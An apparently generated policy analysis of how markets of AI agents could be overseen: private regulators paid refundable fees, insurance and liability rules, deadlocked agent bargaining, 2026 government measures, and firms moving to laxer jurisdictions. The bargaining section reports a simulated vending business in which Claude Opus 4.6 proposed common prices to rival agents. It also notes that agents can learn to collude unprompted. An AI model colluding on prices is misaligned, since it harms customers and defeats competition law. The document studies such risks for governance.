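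Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 firms that tend to copy whoever is doing best. With bounties, regulators stopped investing in careful work, and firms behaved as if there were no regulators. With refundable payments, many but not all regulators became careful. This is because once firms are safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.20 and a careful one only 0.20 (top row of the table), so regulators become less careful until some firms start taking risks again.

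The payment must also be large enough to make careful work profitable. If it is too large, however, regulators keep investing where the risks are small, and slow down firms that society would prefer to move fast. A government agency with the same detection rate deterred more unsafe behaviour than the private regulators did, but caused far more of this overregulation because it never eased its oversight. Bova and colleagues found that overregulation stops being a serious concern when AI does enough harm to outsiders, for example a fifth as much harm as benefit.

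These results depend on the government discovering every violation that a regulator misses. Suppose it discovers only a share q. A careless regulator whose firms are unsafe then keeps the payment g with probability 1 − q, and careful work pays only if

g − 1 > (1 − q)g, or qg > 1.

If the government finds one in four of the violations that private regulators miss, the payment must exceed 4 instead of 1. A government that uses private regulators therefore still has to monitor the market itself, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

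The model also leaves out competition through leniency, because it assigns firms to regulators at fixed profits and no firm can choose a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that firms free to negotiate would pay more to regulators who judged them favourably. A refundable payment would then have to outweigh those extra fees as well as the cost of careful work. A later paper, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), also models users who decide whether to trust an AI system, and likewise finds that regulators' incentives are important. Neither model simulates agents trading with one another.

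### Insurance and liability

Insurers can supervise firms without the power to write rules. Suppose an AI booking agent has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 100,000 euros, and having a person approve large payments would reduce this to 1 per cent. The check would lower the insurer's expected annual cost from 3,000 euros to 1,000, so the insurer could offer firms that add it a discount of up to 2,000 euros. Premiums could also reflect spending limits, the quality of a firm's logs and its record of claims.

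To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often agents fail. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mainly record dramatic incidents, and that firms have reputational reasons not to disclose the rest. Insurers could gradually build better records from claims, but early premiums will be partly guesswork.

Premiums also leave out harm that the firm will never have to pay for. An agent that joins a price-fixing cartel makes money for its owner while customers bear the loss. Unless those customers can detect the cartel and sue, the insurer has no reason to charge the owner more.

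Correlated losses cause a different problem because they force insurers to hold larger reserves, which raises premiums. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a 100,000-euro loss. It should expect ten losses a year, for a total of 1 million euros. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2 per cent, so 2 million euros will almost always cover the claims. But if all the agents run on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100 million euros in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much in reserve. If holding reserves costs 3 per cent a year, the premium for each agent rises from about 1,060 euros to 4,000.

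An insurer could respond by charging more to cover agents that run on a very popular model. This would give owners a financial reason to choose different models, adding variety that a market of near-identical agents badly needs. However, variety may reduce correlated errors less than hoped. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Insurers would probably exclude some risks of the very largest losses or want a government to share them.

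Insurance against claims works only if the law can determine who owes what. Reid and colleagues describe three reasons this may be difficult when many agents contribute to a loss. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but not show which step was decisive. There may also have been no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, as when thousands of agents ask one guesthouse for a quote. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third.

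Dividing liability equally among firms can leave none of them with a financial reason to prevent an error, even if the split seems fair. Suppose an error costs travellers an average of 9 euros per booking, and the travel agent's firm, the booking firm and the search firm could each prevent it with a check costing 4 euros. If a court makes each firm pay a third of the loss, none will run the check, because a firm would spend 4 euros to save itself 3. If the booking firm is liable for the full 9 euros, it will pay for the check.

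There is a good argument for assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend attaching it to a role, such as the owner of a system, instead of relying on investigators to find a culprit afterwards. The responsible firm would need enough money or insurance to pay the victim, and could then use contracts to recover money from others whose agents were at fault. For harm with no decisive cause, every participant in the market could pay a small charge into a fund that compensates victims.

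All these arrangements require a person or company that can be sued. If an agent keeps running after its owner has dissolved the company, there may be nobody to sue. Some legal scholars discuss whether an agent could itself be a legal person, but a judgment against an agent with no assets would not compensate anyone.

### Stepping in when bargaining fails

Regulators and courts mostly look for someone who broke a rule, but agents can fail to trade even when everyone follows the rules. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, study a proposed market in which creators' agents sell AI companies access to books, music and articles. In one of their examples, the seller's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, and the buyer's agent leaves after two. The two agents will never make a deal, even if some price would suit both the creator and the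 AI company. If thousands of copies of these programs are in use, the same deadlock recurs thousands of times before anyone notices.

Jurcys and Fenwick propose a Supervised Agentic Framework with three layers:

1. Existing law, including copyright, contract, competition and consumer law, applies to agents' deals as it does to people's.
2. Technical rules govern the bargaining itself. Agents must disclose basic facts, keep logs that auditors can read and give some explanation of their offers. Creators can also compare an offer with typical licensing terms.
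3. Outside institutions watch the market as a whole, and intervene when agents fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude.

Existing law offers no remedy for the deadlocked agents, because both have behaved legally. A technical rule could require every agent to stay in a negotiation for at least four offers, but only if the rule's designers had foreseen the problem. An institution that could see the whole market would notice that thousands of negotiations were ending without a deal, and could then change the rule.

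The third layer would also cover bargaining that succeeds at other people's expense. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its price coordination had worked. They suggest that large operators submit their pricing and negotiating programs for review. Reviewers would have to test agents built on language models as well as read their instructions, because agents can learn to collude without being told to.

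One suggested technical safeguard is the "most favoured nation" protection that Jurcys and Fenwick mention. It might, for example, promise a creator terms as good as those any other creator receives. Such a promise protects people with weak agents, but it could backfire by making prices less negotiable, because a buyer that must extend every concession to all sellers has a strong reason to make none.

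Jurcys and Fenwick call their aim deliberately modest and do not say who would run the third layer, what it could order or who would pay for it. Nobody has tested the framework. Its main contribution is the idea that public oversight should deal with markets where honest agents cannot reach agreement, as well as with fraud and price-fixing.

### What governments had done by late 2026

Government guidance on agents grew quickly in 2026, but most of it covered how a single organisation should manage its own agents. In January, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance on governing individual agents. They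 also cite the Singapore framework for practices that matter between firms, such as tagging data so investigators can trace a bad instruction to its source.

Reid and colleagues cover markets more fully in their publication for the Australian government, since they analyse all three tiers. But the government only commissioned the work. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the publication does not commit the government to any course of action.

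In the United States, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

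| Measure | Binding? | Does it reach markets between agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | No | Slightly, through advice on tracing data between agents |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | No, it advises organisations on their own use of agents |
| Australian report | No | Yes, but only as analysis |
| US accord | No | No, it covers six companies' internal controls |
| Existing contract, competition and consumer law | Yes | Yes, where courts can identify a responsible person or firm |

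Under the accord, as in a regulatory market, companies hire outside supervisors. But in Hadfield and Clark's design, the government also licenses the supervisors, sets the outcomes they must achieve and can put a lenient one out of business. Without those powers, the companies' freedom to choose their auditors creates the danger that Hadfield and Clark describe. The audits could still help agent markets indirectly, because these companies supply many of the models that agents use. But an auditor inside one AI company cannot see whether a dozen booking firms are charging the same commission.

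Oversight between firms therefore depends mostly on existing law, and nobody yet knows how well that will work. Reid and colleagues say that lawyers and regulators still have to determine how to apply many general legal principles to agents' conduct.

Technical standards have similar gaps. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires firms to log the chain of actions their agents take. But Reid and colleagues found no standards body that had brought operators together to agree on market-wide halts, and no institution responsible for making different suppliers' identity systems work together.

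### Moving to a market with weaker rules

An agent can move to a server in another country in seconds, so strict rules in one place may send it elsewhere. Suppose audits and bonds add 2 euros to the price of each booking in a strict market, while a lax market requires neither. Fraud costs travellers an average of 1 euro per booking in the strict market and 5 in the lax one. Travellers who know this will stay in the strict market, because they pay 2 euros more but lose 4 euros less to fraud. Those who don't know may choose the lax market for its lower price.

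Good information would not help if outsiders bore the harm. If the 4 euros of extra harm fell on guesthouses whose websites crashed, both the traveller and the booking firm would gain by moving to where the rules are looser. Strict rules are therefore most likely to drive trade away when they protect people outside the deal, who are also the people who most need a government to act for them.

A government keeps some power over agents that have left its jurisdiction, because many of them still need something within its borders. A hotel cannot move to another country, so Portugal could require its hotels to accept bookings only from agents under an approved regulator, wherever the agents run. It could place a similar duty on banks. Such rules would have little effect on agents that sell purely digital services, such as translation, to foreign customers and take payment in cryptocurrency.

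Countries could also agree on common rules, but this is slow. Hadfield and Clark describe an effort to harmonise the regulation of medical devices that began in 1992 and had failed to produce a common system after twenty years. They would instead let one private regulator hold licences from several countries. In their example, seven regulators check facial-recognition systems by different methods:

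| Regulators | Method | Canada | Japan | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Check the training data | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
| 4 to 6 | Test the system's results statistically | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask a human jury | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

A company that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries and deal with only one supervisor, although it may have to meet a different target in each. Every country keeps the right to set its own target and withdraw the licence it has granted. A small country can rely on checks that a richer one has paid for.

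This arrangement makes compliance cheaper, which weakens one reason for moving. It doesn't stop a country from attracting agents by requiring nothing. Other countries would have to exclude agents based there or require them to hire a recognised regulator before trading, and both responses need identity checks that open markets lack.

The same conflict arises within countries. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump sought to prevent American states from adopting rules that would hinder AI development. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single federal framework that would override state laws. A national rule would stop firms from moving to the most permissive state. But it would also stop a strict state from protecting its residents if the national rule were weak, and from testing a rule for agent markets that other states could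 copy.
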